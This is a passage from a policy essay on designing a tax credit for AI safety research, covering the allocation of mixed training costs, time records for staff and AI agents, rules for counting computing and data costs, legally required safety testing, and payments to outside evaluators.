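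Companies can still claim the additional cost of the research. But Patricia Sweeney, a tax practitioner quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *Second Circuit Affirms Union Carbide, Limiting Research Credits for Supply Costs*, said they would have to prove they wouldn't have incurred it otherwise. The IRS treats electricity similarly. Power for a laboratory's lights is overhead, but the extra power for a high-energy laser can count as a research supply.

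Much of the cost of a mixed training run is like the cost of Union Carbide's raw materials, because the developer would have spent that money even if it had cared only about coding.

### One project, five methods

Suppose Matrix spends $80 million on a post-training project. Of this, $10 million pays for work that serves only safety, such as writing dangerous requests and checking whether the model refuses them. Another $20 million pays for work that serves only capabilities, such as writing coding problems. The remaining $50 million pays for work that serves both, mainly the training runs.

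| Method | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, with an 80% threshold | None | $0 |
| Separable safety work only | $10m | $2.5m |
| Common costs divided 10 to 20 | $10m + (⅓ × $50m) = $26.7m | $6.7m |
| 25% of common costs | $10m + (25% × $50m) = $22.5m | $5.6m |
| Extra cost of including safety | $14m | $3.5m |

The last row assumes that Matrix could have done the project without any safety work for $66 million. Safety therefore added $14 million, of which $10 million was separate work and $4 million was common costs, perhaps because the training runs took longer. The 10-to-20 split attributes $16.7 million of the common costs to safety, more than four times the $4 million that safety added to them.

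The method also changes how strongly the credit encourages safety work. If Matrix is deciding whether to include safety in the project, the relevant cost is $14 million. With a statutory rate of 25%, a credit for separable work would cover 18% of that cost, while the 10-to-20 split would cover 48%.

### Which methods could an auditor check?

An all-or-nothing rule requires the fewest records, because most projects will be far above or below the threshold. But a small change in what a project includes can decide whether it earns any credit. If the law treated the $50 million of common work as safety work, Matrix's project would be 75% safety and earn nothing. If Matrix moved $5 million of coding work into another project, the share would rise to exactly 80% and the remaining $75 million would earn a credit of $18.75 million. An auditor could confirm every invoice and still have no good way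 to determine whether the coding work belonged in the original project.

Separable safety work is the easiest to audit. Matrix would need time sheets, invoices and computing logs for tasks whose only purpose was safety, and an auditor could check a claim against the instructions staff received. But Matrix could split its training to get a larger credit. Suppose it replaces the $50 million of common work with $32 million of capabilities training and $20 million of safety training. The work now costs $2 million more, but the credit rises by $5 million. Matrix would have a reason to do this even if teaching safety throughout the training produced a safer model.

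Dividing common costs in proportion to separate costs needs the same records, plus equally good ones for the capabilities work. It also magnifies mistakes. If Matrix relabels $1 million of coding work as safety, the ratio becomes 11 to 19 and the credit rises by about $667,000, compared with $250,000 if only separable work counts. Matrix could also move $10 million of coding work to another project, which would make the ratio 10 to 10 and raise the credit to $8.75 million. The ratio may also have little to do with the common costs, since coding problems could be expensive to write but cheap to train on.

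With a fixed 25% share, Matrix would have to show which costs were common and that safety was a real part of that work. It could try to make capabilities work look common by adding a few refusal examples to its coding runs. If it did this with all $20 million in capabilities work, its credit would rise by $1.25 million. A minimum like Treasury's 10% would help prevent this. For example, a run might count as common only if safety examples made up at least a tenth of its training data, which an auditor could check from the data files.

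The extra-cost method requires an estimate of what a project would have cost without its safety work. Matrix would need a budget for that version, which it should prepare before starting, and preferably small experiments comparing the cost of training with and without safety examples. If it claimed that the version without safety work would have cost $56 million instead of $66 million, its credit would rise from $3.5 million to $6 million, and an auditor would struggle to disprove the lower cost estimate. Union Carbide was making its products for sale anyway, which gave the courts an obvious comparison, but a developer rarely trains the same model twice. Even the right comparison is debatable, because a developer might not be able to sell a chatbot with no safety training.

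A fixed share is the best compromise, but 25% may be too high. At 10%, Matrix would receive $3.75 million, close to the $3.5 million it would get for the extra cost, and an auditor wouldn't have to imagine another version of the project. One invented example isn't enough to determine the right percentage. Treasury could ask several developers to run detailed comparisons, then base the share on the results.

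Two other rules would limit abuse. A developer should treat all post-training of the same model as one project, which would make it harder to shift costs between projects. If the law offers a choice of methods, the developer should have to choose one before the work begins and keep using it. Otherwise, it would calculate the credit each way at the end of the year and claim the largest.

### Time records for people and AI agents

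Every method except the simplest threshold depends on knowing who worked on what. The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* lost partly because it estimated its employees' research time without keeping records. British rules allow more use of estimates, but HMRC's *Recommended approach to claims and record keeping (part 5)* advises companies to base them on facts and record how they reached each figure. New Zealand requires documents to support any division of staff time, according to Inland Revenue's *Record keeping*.

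A research job title doesn't make all of an employee's costs eligible. In an example from HMRC's *CIRD83200*, a company can claim a research director's fares to a planning meeting and a review of a feasibility study, but not to a board meeting. HMRC also lets companies divide holiday and sick pay in the same proportion as working time, so if a researcher spends 60% of her working hours on eligible research, the company can include 60% of her holiday pay.

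A developer could ask its researchers to record their time each week as safety, capabilities or both. A researcher who spent a day repairing software that every training team uses would record it as "both", and the developer would count that time among the common costs. Without the third category, she would have to choose between safety and capabilities, and the developer would prefer her to choose safety.

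For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, a developer should record the cost of each task rather than the hours spent. An agent that edits a file for an hour might cost $2, while one that spends the hour running experiments on hundreds of chips might cost $2,000. The 80% wage rule wouldn't apply to agents, because they earn no wages. Their cost is mostly computing, and dividing the cost of computing that many tasks share is a separate accounting problem.

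Agents can leave much better records than people do, because a log can include the instruction an agent received, when it started and every command it ran. But a developer could ask a model to write a plausible safety purpose for each of last year's tasks, so an auditor should give more weight to the original instruction than to any label the developer added later. If an agent investigating dangerous answers receives a new instruction to speed up training, the developer should start a new task in the log at that point.

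The people who supervise agents still need their own time records. Suppose an engineer oversees 20 agents, 15 working on safety and five on coding. The coding agents keep failing, so she spends 70% of her week on them. Under the IRS's time rule, only 30% of her wages would count as spending on safety work, even though 75% of her agents were doing it.

An auditor could not read the logs of millions of tasks and would have to sample them. If an auditor picked 400 tasks of similar cost at random and found that 30% were for safety, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. On a $20 million bill for agents, that is $900,000 of spending, or $225,000 of credit. The auditor should draw the sample, since a developer could leave out tasks that weaken its claim.

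## Which computing and data costs should count?

A safety credit should count what a developer spends on renting computing power and licensing data for safety research, plus depreciation on its own chips while they are used for that research. It should not count the purchase price of chips. The existing research credit covers rented computing only under conditions that a large developer may not meet, and it excludes depreciation and data licences.

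### What section 41 counts

Section 41 counts three kinds of cost when a company does its own research. The first is wages. The second is supplies, which means physical items other than land, buildings and anything the company would depreciate (deduct over its useful life). Glassware that breaks in a month can be a supply, but a server that lasts five years can't, because the company would depreciate it. A data licence isn't a supply either, because it isn't a physical item.

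The third is payment to someone else for the right to use computers in qualified research. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal site, says this is the largest of the three for many AI start-ups. Treasury requires that someone other than the claimant own and operate the computer, that it be off the claimant's premises, and that the claimant not be its "primary user".

The last condition made sense when companies bought hours on a shared mainframe, but it is hard to apply to a data centre. Suppose Matrix reserves 10,000 chips for a year in a building that holds 100,000. If "the computer" is a chip or a rack of chips, Matrix is its only user and can't claim the rent. If it is the whole building, Matrix uses a tenth of it and probably can.

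### OpenAI's request to Treasury

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Treasury to modernise this rule. Andrew Leahey, a law professor who supported the request in Bloomberg Tax, thinks the rule's conditions are meant to stop a company from renting its own computer back to itself. He considers exclusive use poor evidence of such an arrangement, because AI companies reserve computing capacity for security and performance.

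The security point is even stronger for a safety credit, because researchers who deliberately train a deceptive model should keep it on machines that nobody else uses. Under the present rule, that precaution could disqualify them from the credit.

Leahey proposes a safe harbour under which Treasury would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises and bears the risks of ownership. The IRS could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the company would lose money if the chips fell in value.

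Some of OpenAI's arrangements would be hard to place on either side of that line. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* describes a planned campus in Milam County, Texas, that SB Energy will build and operate. OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy and reportedly controls how the site groups, cools and powers its chips. In a separate deal for sites across the country, OpenAI and Oracle reportedly share the risk of cost overruns. An examiner could treat OpenAI as a tenant with exacting requirements or as a part-owner that leaves maintenance to someone else.

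A lot of money depends on which computing costs count. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). If all of that $10.59 billion were qualifying computer rent and earned the research credit's average effective rate of 8.2%, the credit would be worth about $870 million. That is probably too high, since some of the money may have paid for other things or for work that isn't qualified research. OpenAI's losses would also delay its use of the credit.

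The main argument against the change is that most of this subsidy would go to capabilities research, because section 41 treats all technical research alike. A safety credit could drop the primary-user condition for safety research alone, which would cost much less. Congress could write this exception into the statute without waiting for Treasury to settle the general rule.

Treasury doesn't appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's request. Before that request, the rule wasn't an obvious priority for business in general. In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendations for Items to be Included on the 2026–2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) asked for guidance on how to substantiate research credit claims but didn't mention rented computers.

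The year before, OpenAI had made a different request, asking the administration to work with Congress to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). That credit would subsidise building data centres, whatever the company then used them for.

### Meta's "pilot models"

On September 30, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta claims the credit for chips it owns by classifying its AI data centres as "pilot models" and the chips as research supplies. According to Dina (2026), in *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*, the newspaper relied on securities filings and four people with knowledge of Meta's operations. Meta began doing this two years ago, and it labels chips for AI data centres differently from chips for ordinary ones.

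Meta's research credits were $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. Some press reports put the benefit at about $4 billion, which covers only 2025. *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* (Collins, 2026) gets about $6 billion by adding 2024 and 2025.

Both figures cover all of Meta's research credits, including those for engineers' wages. If credits for ordinary research had stayed at $700 million a year, the data centres would account for about $4.5 billion over the two years, or less if ordinary research grew. Meta may also have to wait to use some of the credits. It had $7.85 billion in unused federal credits at the end of 2025 and expected a minimum tax on large companies to prevent it from using some of its tax benefits.

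The legal argument starts with Treasury's regulation under section 174, which defines a pilot model as a version of a product that a company builds to resolve uncertainty about the design. A pilot model can be full-sized and working, and the company can use it afterwards. In *Little Sandy Coal*, the appeals court gave some support to a shipbuilder's similar argument by holding that building a prototype can count as experimentation.

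Meta would still have to say what it was uncertain about, such as whether a new network design would let 100,000 chips train one model without constant failures. It would then need to show that it compared several designs. Meta declined to tell the newspaper what made its data centres experimental. A spokesman said the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and used incentives that Congress had established.

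The exclusion for depreciable property is a bigger obstacle. Meta could argue that its chips are materials in an experimental structure, like the steel in a prototype ship. But the shipbuilder sold its ships, while Meta keeps its chips and can earn money from them for years, which is normally why a company depreciates property. The IRS could also argue, as it did against Union Carbide, that the company would have bought the materials anyway.

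Tax specialists disagree about the approach. EY, which audits Meta, approved it and has since pitched it to other companies. Lisa De Simone, a former tax adviser at EY, noted that Meta's own accountants are warning investors that the IRS could overturn billions of dollars in benefits. One person told the newspaper that some of Meta's finance staff had doubted the claim too.

Meta's reserve for disputed tax positions rose by 45% in two years, to $18.74 billion, and Meta lists research credits first among the causes of uncertainty. The reserve also covers a long dispute over payments between Meta and its foreign subsidiaries, so the increase doesn't measure how likely the data centre claim is to fail. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion a year in research credits, but Dina says none of them has flagged the credit as a risk.

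The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that often criticises corporate tax breaks, objects to the claim on principle. In *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, it argues that Congress didn't create the credit to subsidise whatever equipment a technology company needs for its business. It adds that Meta is already fighting the IRS over whether more than $4 billion of Mark Zuckerberg's pay counts as research expenditure.

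The critics seem to have the better argument about depreciable property, though no court appears to have ruled on Meta's approach. ITEP calculates that Meta's 2025 credits equal about a sixth of the $22 billion annual cost of the corporate research credit. A safety credit should expressly exclude chips from its definition of supplies. Otherwise, a developer could build a data centre with an experimental security system and claim the credit for everything inside it.

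### Cloud computing and data in Britain

Britain added cloud computing and data licences to its eligible costs for accounting periods that began on or after April 1, 2023. Cloud computing includes remote storage, hardware, operating systems and software platforms, and a data licence is a right to use a collection of digital data. Britain has no primary-user test, so a developer can claim the rent on a cluster even if it reserves the whole cluster for its research. If it also uses the cluster for other work, it divides the cost on a reasonable basis.

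The British credit doesn't cover depreciation on a company's own chips, although companies can get a separate deduction for research equipment. Like the American credit, it therefore favours renting chips over buying them.

### One project under five rules

Suppose Matrix runs a project that counts entirely as safety research and spends the following in a year:

- $5 million on researchers' wages
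- $15 million on rented computing
- $2 million on data licences, including one for a hospital's records of mistakes by medical chatbots

It also uses chips that it bought at the start of the year for $40 million. They should last five years, so they lose $8 million in value each year. This brings the total cost for the year to $30 million.

The table applies the proposed 25% rate to every set of rules, so that only the list of eligible costs varies. The actual British and American rates differ from 25%.

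| Rules | Wages | Rented computing | Owned chips | Data licences | Total | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Matrix is the primary user | $5m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5m | $1.25m |
| US, Matrix isn't the primary user | $5m | $15m | $0 | $0 | $20m | $5m |
| Same, with chips claimed as supplies | $5m | $15m | $40m | $0 | $60m | $15m |
| UK | $5m | $15m | $0 | $2m | $22m | $5.5m |
| All costs of the project | $5m | $15m | $8m | $2m | $30m | $7.5m |

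The primary-user condition alone changes the credit by $3.75 million. Under Meta's approach, the claim is twice what the project cost that year. If Matrix used the chips only for safety research for five years, depreciation would also total $40 million. But if Matrix moved them to serving customers after the first year, only $8 million of depreciation would count, whereas Meta's approach would already have counted the full price.

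Data licences make little difference here, but they matter for some kinds of research. A team studying how chatbots give harmful medical advice may need records that only a hospital has. The law should cover data licensed for a named safety project and exclude general collections of text, images or code, which mainly make models more capable. If Matrix can resell the data or use it to train its next product, it should be able to claim only part of the price.

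### Should a company's own chips count?

Leaving out owned chips would favour developers that rent. Two companies could run the same experiment on the same number of chips, and only the one renting them would get a credit for the computing. The other might then rent chips for safety research and use its own for capabilities research, claiming the credit without changing the research it does.

The tax deduction for chips isn't by itself a reason to exclude them from the credit, because wages are also fully deductible and still earn the research credit. The usual objection to counting chips is that they already get generous tax treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that a now-permanent rule lets companies deduct 100% of the cost of qualifying equipment in its first year. ITEP reports that accelerated depreciation, which lets companies deduct equipment sooner than it wears out, saved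 Meta $5 billion in 2025.

A safety credit should spread the price of chips evenly over their expected life and count only the hours they are used for safety research. It should not copy the depreciation figure from a company's tax return. With a 100% first-year deduction, Matrix's tax depreciation would be $40 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, which brings back the problem with Meta's approach.

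Even an hourly charge can encourage waste. Suppose depreciation comes to $2 for each hour a chip runs, and electricity costs another 15 cents. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, an extra hour of research costs Matrix only the electricity, but a 25% credit on the depreciation is worth 50 cents. Matrix would make 35 cents an hour by running pointless experiments overnight. It would have the same incentive with rented computing it has already paid for.

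For now, idle chips are probably rare. Anthropic has told investors that demand for computing has historically exceeded the company's capacity, according to Gan. But the shortage may not last. A developer could set a computing budget for each project before it begins, and the tax authority could question any hours above that budget. For work on chips that would otherwise be idle, the law could also count electricity but not depreciation, if the developer can identify those chips from its logs.

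### When AI agents do the research

These rules will matter more as AI agents take over work that researchers now do. Fist and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which models outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. A company that worked this way would spend less on wages and more on computing.

Suppose Matrix spends $5 million on wages and $15 million on rented computing for a safety project. It then gives most of the work to AI agents, so wages fall to $1 million and computing rises to $19 million. If Matrix is the primary user of the computers, its countable costs under the US rules fall from $5 million to $1 million, and a 25% credit falls from $1.25 million to $250,000. Under the British rules, the full $20 million counts both before and after the change.

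An AI agent doing research needs chips to run the model that processes results and chooses what to try next. It may need many more chips to run the experiments. A safety credit should cover both uses when the project is safety research. It should exclude the cost of training the agent's model, because the developer can also use that model for other work.

The law also has to set a price for a developer's use of its own model. Suppose Matrix sells access at $10 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but spends $3 on chips and electricity to process them. If its safety agents use 100 billion tokens, this use comes to $1 million at the customer price and $300,000 at cost. A credit for spending should use the $300,000 because Matrix never paid anyone the rest, even if capacity was short and it gave up sales to run the agents.

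If Matrix uses another company's model instead, the full price is a real expense, but it is less clear how section 41 would treat it. Matrix is paying for the use of someone else's computers, for software, and perhaps for something like a contractor's research. A safety credit should explicitly address this kind of payment, or similar claims could get different results depending on how each contract described the service.

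Agents also remove the limit that hiring puts on claims. A developer can't easily double its number of safety researchers in a week, but it can run 1,000 copies of an agent instead of 500. As long as Matrix pays 75% of the extra cost, it has little reason to waste computing on purpose, but it does have a reason to run large experiments that are only loosely related to safety and might also improve a product.

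### How could anyone check the safety share of a pool?

According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. A company might use a chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and to test a safety method in the afternoon, so an invoice for the chip can't show how much of its cost was for safety.

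An auditor can fairly easily check total computing costs against invoices, electricity use and the number of chips. Gan cites research showing that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that a cloud provider can see whether its customer is training a model or running one. Neither method can easily show whether a training run is meant to make a model safer. To determine that, an auditor would need to read the instructions, code and results from a sample of jobs.

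A developer should therefore label every job in the pool, including those it doesn't claim for. The labelled hours would have to add up to the total, so an auditor could see how the unclaimed hours were used. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing came from one week of labels. That is a reasonable start for an estimate but a poor basis for a tax claim, because a developer that knew which week counted could schedule its safety tests for that week. An auditor could instead choose several weeks at random after the year ended, or require labels all year.

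A company's statements to investors are another check on its claim. If a developer told investors that safety took 6% of its research computing and then claimed a credit for 20%, it would have to explain the difference.

A developer with a pool of interchangeable chips can also choose which ones to count as used for safety research. Suppose Matrix's pool provides 60 million hours on rented chips at $2.50 an hour and 40 million on its own chips at $2 an hour. Safety research uses 10 million hours. If the credit covers only rented computing, Matrix can assign all of its safety jobs to rented chips and claim $25 million. If Matrix must instead divide its safety hours between rented and owned chips in the same proportion as the whole pool, it can claim 6 million rented hours, or $15 million.

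Counting both kinds of chip at the pool's average cost of $2.30 an hour would give $23 million and remove most of the reason to rearrange jobs. Each type of chip should have its own average, because the chips in real pools aren't perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic warns in its filing that its needs could change, leaving it with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

### Twenty per cent of what?

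OpenAI's broken promise to its risk team shows why it matters which total a percentage refers to. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing it had "secured to date" in 2023, to be provided over four years. Arbel says the team got 1% to 2%, which could be a share of that total or of all the computing OpenAI had when the team received it.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity when it made the pledge and doubled its capacity every year. If it gave the team 20 units immediately, the team would have 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second and 2.5% in the fourth. If it spread the 20 units evenly over four years, the team would get five units a year, or 5% of the total in the first year. The team lasted less than a year, so a share of 1% to 2% would fall short of the pledge under either interpretation. By the fourth year, though, a company could keep the same pledge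 while giving safety a very small share of its computing.

A credit that pays for recorded computing hours doesn't need a minimum safety share. But if Congress also set one, and perhaps required developers to publish their share, it should define the share as safety hours divided by all the computing hours the developer used that year. It should also adjust for the type of chip, because otherwise a developer could meet the minimum by giving its safety researchers the oldest machines.

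## Should the credit cover safety work the law already requires?

A safety credit shouldn't pay large developers for the minimum work the law requires, but it should pay them for doing that work more thoroughly. The minimum is hard to measure because several new laws require each developer to follow a safety framework it wrote. If the credit excluded all required work, developers that promised more would receive less. Treasury could avoid this by excluding the same fixed amount of testing costs for every large developer.

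### What developers must do, and from when

The European Union acted first, with *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the other duties: assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity.

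Three American states rely more on developers' own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them and how it secures unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties from January 1, 2027. Large developers must also register with the state by that date, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

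Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an annual audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)), the same threshold New York uses for its framework duty.

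The federal government has only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

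Much of the work the law requires isn't research by any definition. Registering with New York or reporting an incident wouldn't earn a safety credit even if the law didn't require it. The legal requirements overlap with safety research in testing models for dangerous abilities, developing safeguards and protecting model weights.

### Three possible rules

A credit for legally required work is likely to produce little extra safety work, because the developer would have to do the required work anyway. But a developer can usually do more of an activity than the law requires.

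Suppose Matrix spends $40 million on safety research in a year. $10 million pays for the minimum testing the law requires, $6 million pays for more thorough testing of the same dangers, and $24 million pays for research that no law requires.

| Rule | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25% | Credit for another $1m of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude required activities | $24m | $6m | $0 |
| Include them | $40m | $10m | $250,000 |
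| Include only what exceeds the minimum | $30m | $7.5m | $250,000 |

The best argument for excluding required activities is that the company should pay for them itself. Lawmakers have decided that a company building a potentially dangerous model must find out how dangerous it is. A credit would move a quarter of the cost of the testing from the company's owners and customers to taxpayers, and the company would run the same tests.

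But excluding legally required work would remove the credit from some of the most important safety work. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. State frameworks have to address risks on roughly that scale. Matrix would therefore lose the credit for testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but keep it for studying why the model flatters people.

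The case for covering required work is that a law can require testing without specifying how thorough it must be. A developer could satisfy a loosely written law by spending a week asking a model obvious questions about pathogens, or by spending three months with specialists who try to extract the answers indirectly. Covering all safety work, required or not, also spares the IRS from deciding what another agency's law requires. And if each new legal duty reduced their credit, developers would have an extra reason to oppose new safety laws.

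Weak enforcement is another argument for covering required work, because a legal duty doesn't guarantee that a company will do it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York and Illinois can each impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Matrix skipped its $10 million of required testing and each state treated this as one first violation, it would pay at most $3 million in total.

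That comparison leaves out the fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover that a developer risks if it sells in Europe, and the dedicated AI enforcement unit that New York's attorney general announced in November 2026. If state penalties are still too low, raising them would cost taxpayers much less than paying developers to obey the law.

Paying only for the excess is the best of the three rules in principle, because it gives Matrix the same reward for further testing as including everything does but costs the government $2.5 million less. It could still pay for work developers would have done anyway, since they also do a lot voluntarily. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, finds that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks before the state required them.

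### When the minimum is the developer's own promise

Subtracting the legal minimum is easy when the law states it as a number, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly don't. They list the subjects a framework must address and let the developer decide what to do about each. A developer that breaks its own framework can be liable for a penalty, so the commitments it chose become legal duties.

Suppose Matrix and a rival each spend $20 million testing their new models. Matrix had committed in its framework to tests that cost $15 million, and the rival had committed to tests that cost $4 million. If the credit covers only spending beyond these commitments, Matrix earns 25% of $5 million, or $1.25 million, while the rival earns 25% of $16 million, or $4 million. Matrix gets $2.75 million less for the same amount of testing because it made a stronger commitment.

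Matrix could fix this by weakening its framework. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but a developer can make modest promises without saying anything false. Developers already have some reason to promise little, since they can't be fined for breaking a promise they didn't make, and the credit would give them another.

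The rule would work especially badly with the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would require companies to publish a safety framework to get the credit. If the credit then excluded any work the framework promised, a company's best strategy would be to promise as little as it could while still qualifying.

The EU's minimum poses a different problem because it changes over time. If a Matrix researcher invents a better way to detect hidden abilities and other companies adopt it, the method may become part of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. Matrix would then lose the credit for using its own invention. The minimum can also differ between companies. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

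The White House accord isn't law, so its commitments wouldn't count towards a legal minimum. They shouldn't, even though the signatories said they would carry out the measures whether or not the law required them, because subtracting those commitments would punish the companies that signed. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, a credit covering only work beyond the legal minimum would shrink even if the companies did the same work.

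### European aid for going beyond the standard

EU law restricts the subsidies that member states can give to companies, and the European Commission's 2022 guidelines on aid for climate, environmental protection and energy apply the excess-only rule. The Commission's general position is that aid can have an incentive effect if it helps a company go beyond an EU standard, but not if it only covers the cost of meeting the standard. For example, if a factory must keep its emissions below 100 units and installs equipment that cuts them to 40, the government can help pay for the reduction from 100 to 40 but not for getting down to 100.

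The guidelines include an exception that would be useful for a safety credit. A company can receive aid for going beyond the EU standard even when a stricter national law requires it to. The Commission reasons that countries might otherwise hesitate to set stricter standards.

Without a similar exception, one state's law could reduce a federal credit for the whole industry. New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard for the same reason.

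The guidelines also allow aid for meeting an EU standard early, but normally only if the company completes the investment at least 18 months before the standard takes effect. That lead time would be too long for AI. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, so an 18-month rule would have required a developer to complete its investment by July 1, 2026, a few days before the governor signed the law.

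### American tax breaks for required work

Congress has sometimes paid companies to obey the law. Section 44 of the Internal Revenue Code gives small businesses a credit for making themselves accessible to disabled people, for example by adding a ramp or hiring a sign language interpreter. Only spending meant to comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act qualifies. The credit covers half of a company's spending between $250 and $10,250 a year, up to a maximum of $5,000.

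This precedent shows that Congress doesn't always treat a legal duty as a reason to refuse a subsidy. But its justification is that a small shop may struggle to pay for a ramp that mainly benefits other people. A business qualifies only if it had no more than $1 million in receipts or no more than 30 full-time employees in the previous year. The revenue threshold for New York's framework duty is $500 million, 500 times the credit's receipts limit.

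Section 169 of the tax code lets companies deduct the cost of certified pollution controls over five years, or seven for some equipment at coal-fired power stations. A state authority must certify that the equipment conforms to the state's pollution programme or requirements, and a federal authority must certify that it complies with federal rules. So equipment qualifies partly by meeting legal requirements. The tax break costs the government less than a credit would, because the company deducts the same total amount, only sooner. It also matters less now that companies can deduct the full cost of most equipment in its first year.

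Section 169's exclusions are its more useful part. Equipment doesn't qualify if it significantly increases a plant's output or reduces its operating costs. It also doesn't qualify to the extent that it will pay for itself, for instance by selling recovered waste. A safety credit could likewise be stricter about required safeguards that also make a model cheaper to run.

Both tax breaks are mainly for adapting things that already exist. The disability credit excludes new buildings, and apart from the coal exception, section 169 covers only plants that were operating before 1976. The owners of these buildings and plants had built them before the new rules and faced the cost of changing them. AI developers release new models every few months and can plan for the law each time, so they have a much weaker claim to this help.

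### A baseline that developers can't change

One way to keep the excess-only rule would be to subtract only the work that each developer had promised in its framework as of a certain date, so that later promises wouldn't reduce the credit. The date would have to be in the past, such as the day the bill was introduced, or developers would weaken their frameworks before it arrived.

Freezing the frameworks would still favour developers that had promised little by that date, including new companies, which would have no promises to subtract. Freezing could also cut the credit when research was most needed. If Matrix had made an "if-then" commitment to spend $4 million testing an ordinary model but $20 million testing one that could help design a pathogen, its baseline would rise by $16 million when its model crossed that threshold.

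It would be better to set the same baseline for every large developer by regulation. Treasury could exclude the first $10 million spent on testing each new model, much as the disability credit ignores the first $250. Matrix, which spent $16 million on testing, would count $6 million of it. Together with its $24 million of other research, that gives a credit of $7.5 million, the same as in the table, but nobody has to read Matrix's framework to calculate it. Matrix could also promise more in its framework without reducing its credit.

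A floor for each model would also discourage developers from calling small updates new models to claim the credit for retesting them. If Matrix spent $3 million retesting an update it called a new model, none of that spending would qualify, because it would fall below the update's $10 million floor. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue could be exempt from the floor, since the state framework duties don't apply to them.

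The floor should apply only to testing. The state laws require developers to describe their safeguards and security practices but don't require them to invent new ones, so research on a better defence should count in full even if the developer's framework promised it.

Setting the floor would take some judgement. Treasury could ask developers what basic testing costs, but they would benefit from giving a low figure. New York may eventually have better information, because its new AI research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A floor that was somewhat too high or too low would change the cost of the credit, but a developer would still earn 25 cents for each extra dollar spent above it.

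A fixed amount would also protect research plans from changes in other laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits. In November, one of its two sponsors proposed a new version that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). It would also add audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). If the credit subtracted whatever the law required at the time, either version could change the credit for a research project halfway through. Treasury could instead revise the floor every two years and apply the new amount only to models whose testing hadn't begun.

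## Should payments to outside evaluators, nonprofits and universities count?

A safety credit should count everything a developer pays an independent evaluator, not just the 65% that the research credit usually counts. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, won't take developers' money, so the credit should also cover what a developer spends on giving such evaluators access. Donated computing should count at its cost to the developer, because if it counted at the price customers pay, the government could cover most of the cost of the gift.

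### What the research credit pays for outside work

When a company hires someone else to do qualified research, section 41 normally lets it count 65% of the payment. The share is 75% for a nonprofit research consortium that works for at least two unrelated companies. It is 100% for energy research by a university, a federal laboratory or a business with no more than 500 employees. Congress hasn't created a similar category for AI.

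Suppose Matrix pays $4 million for outside safety research, and a 25% safety credit copies these shares:

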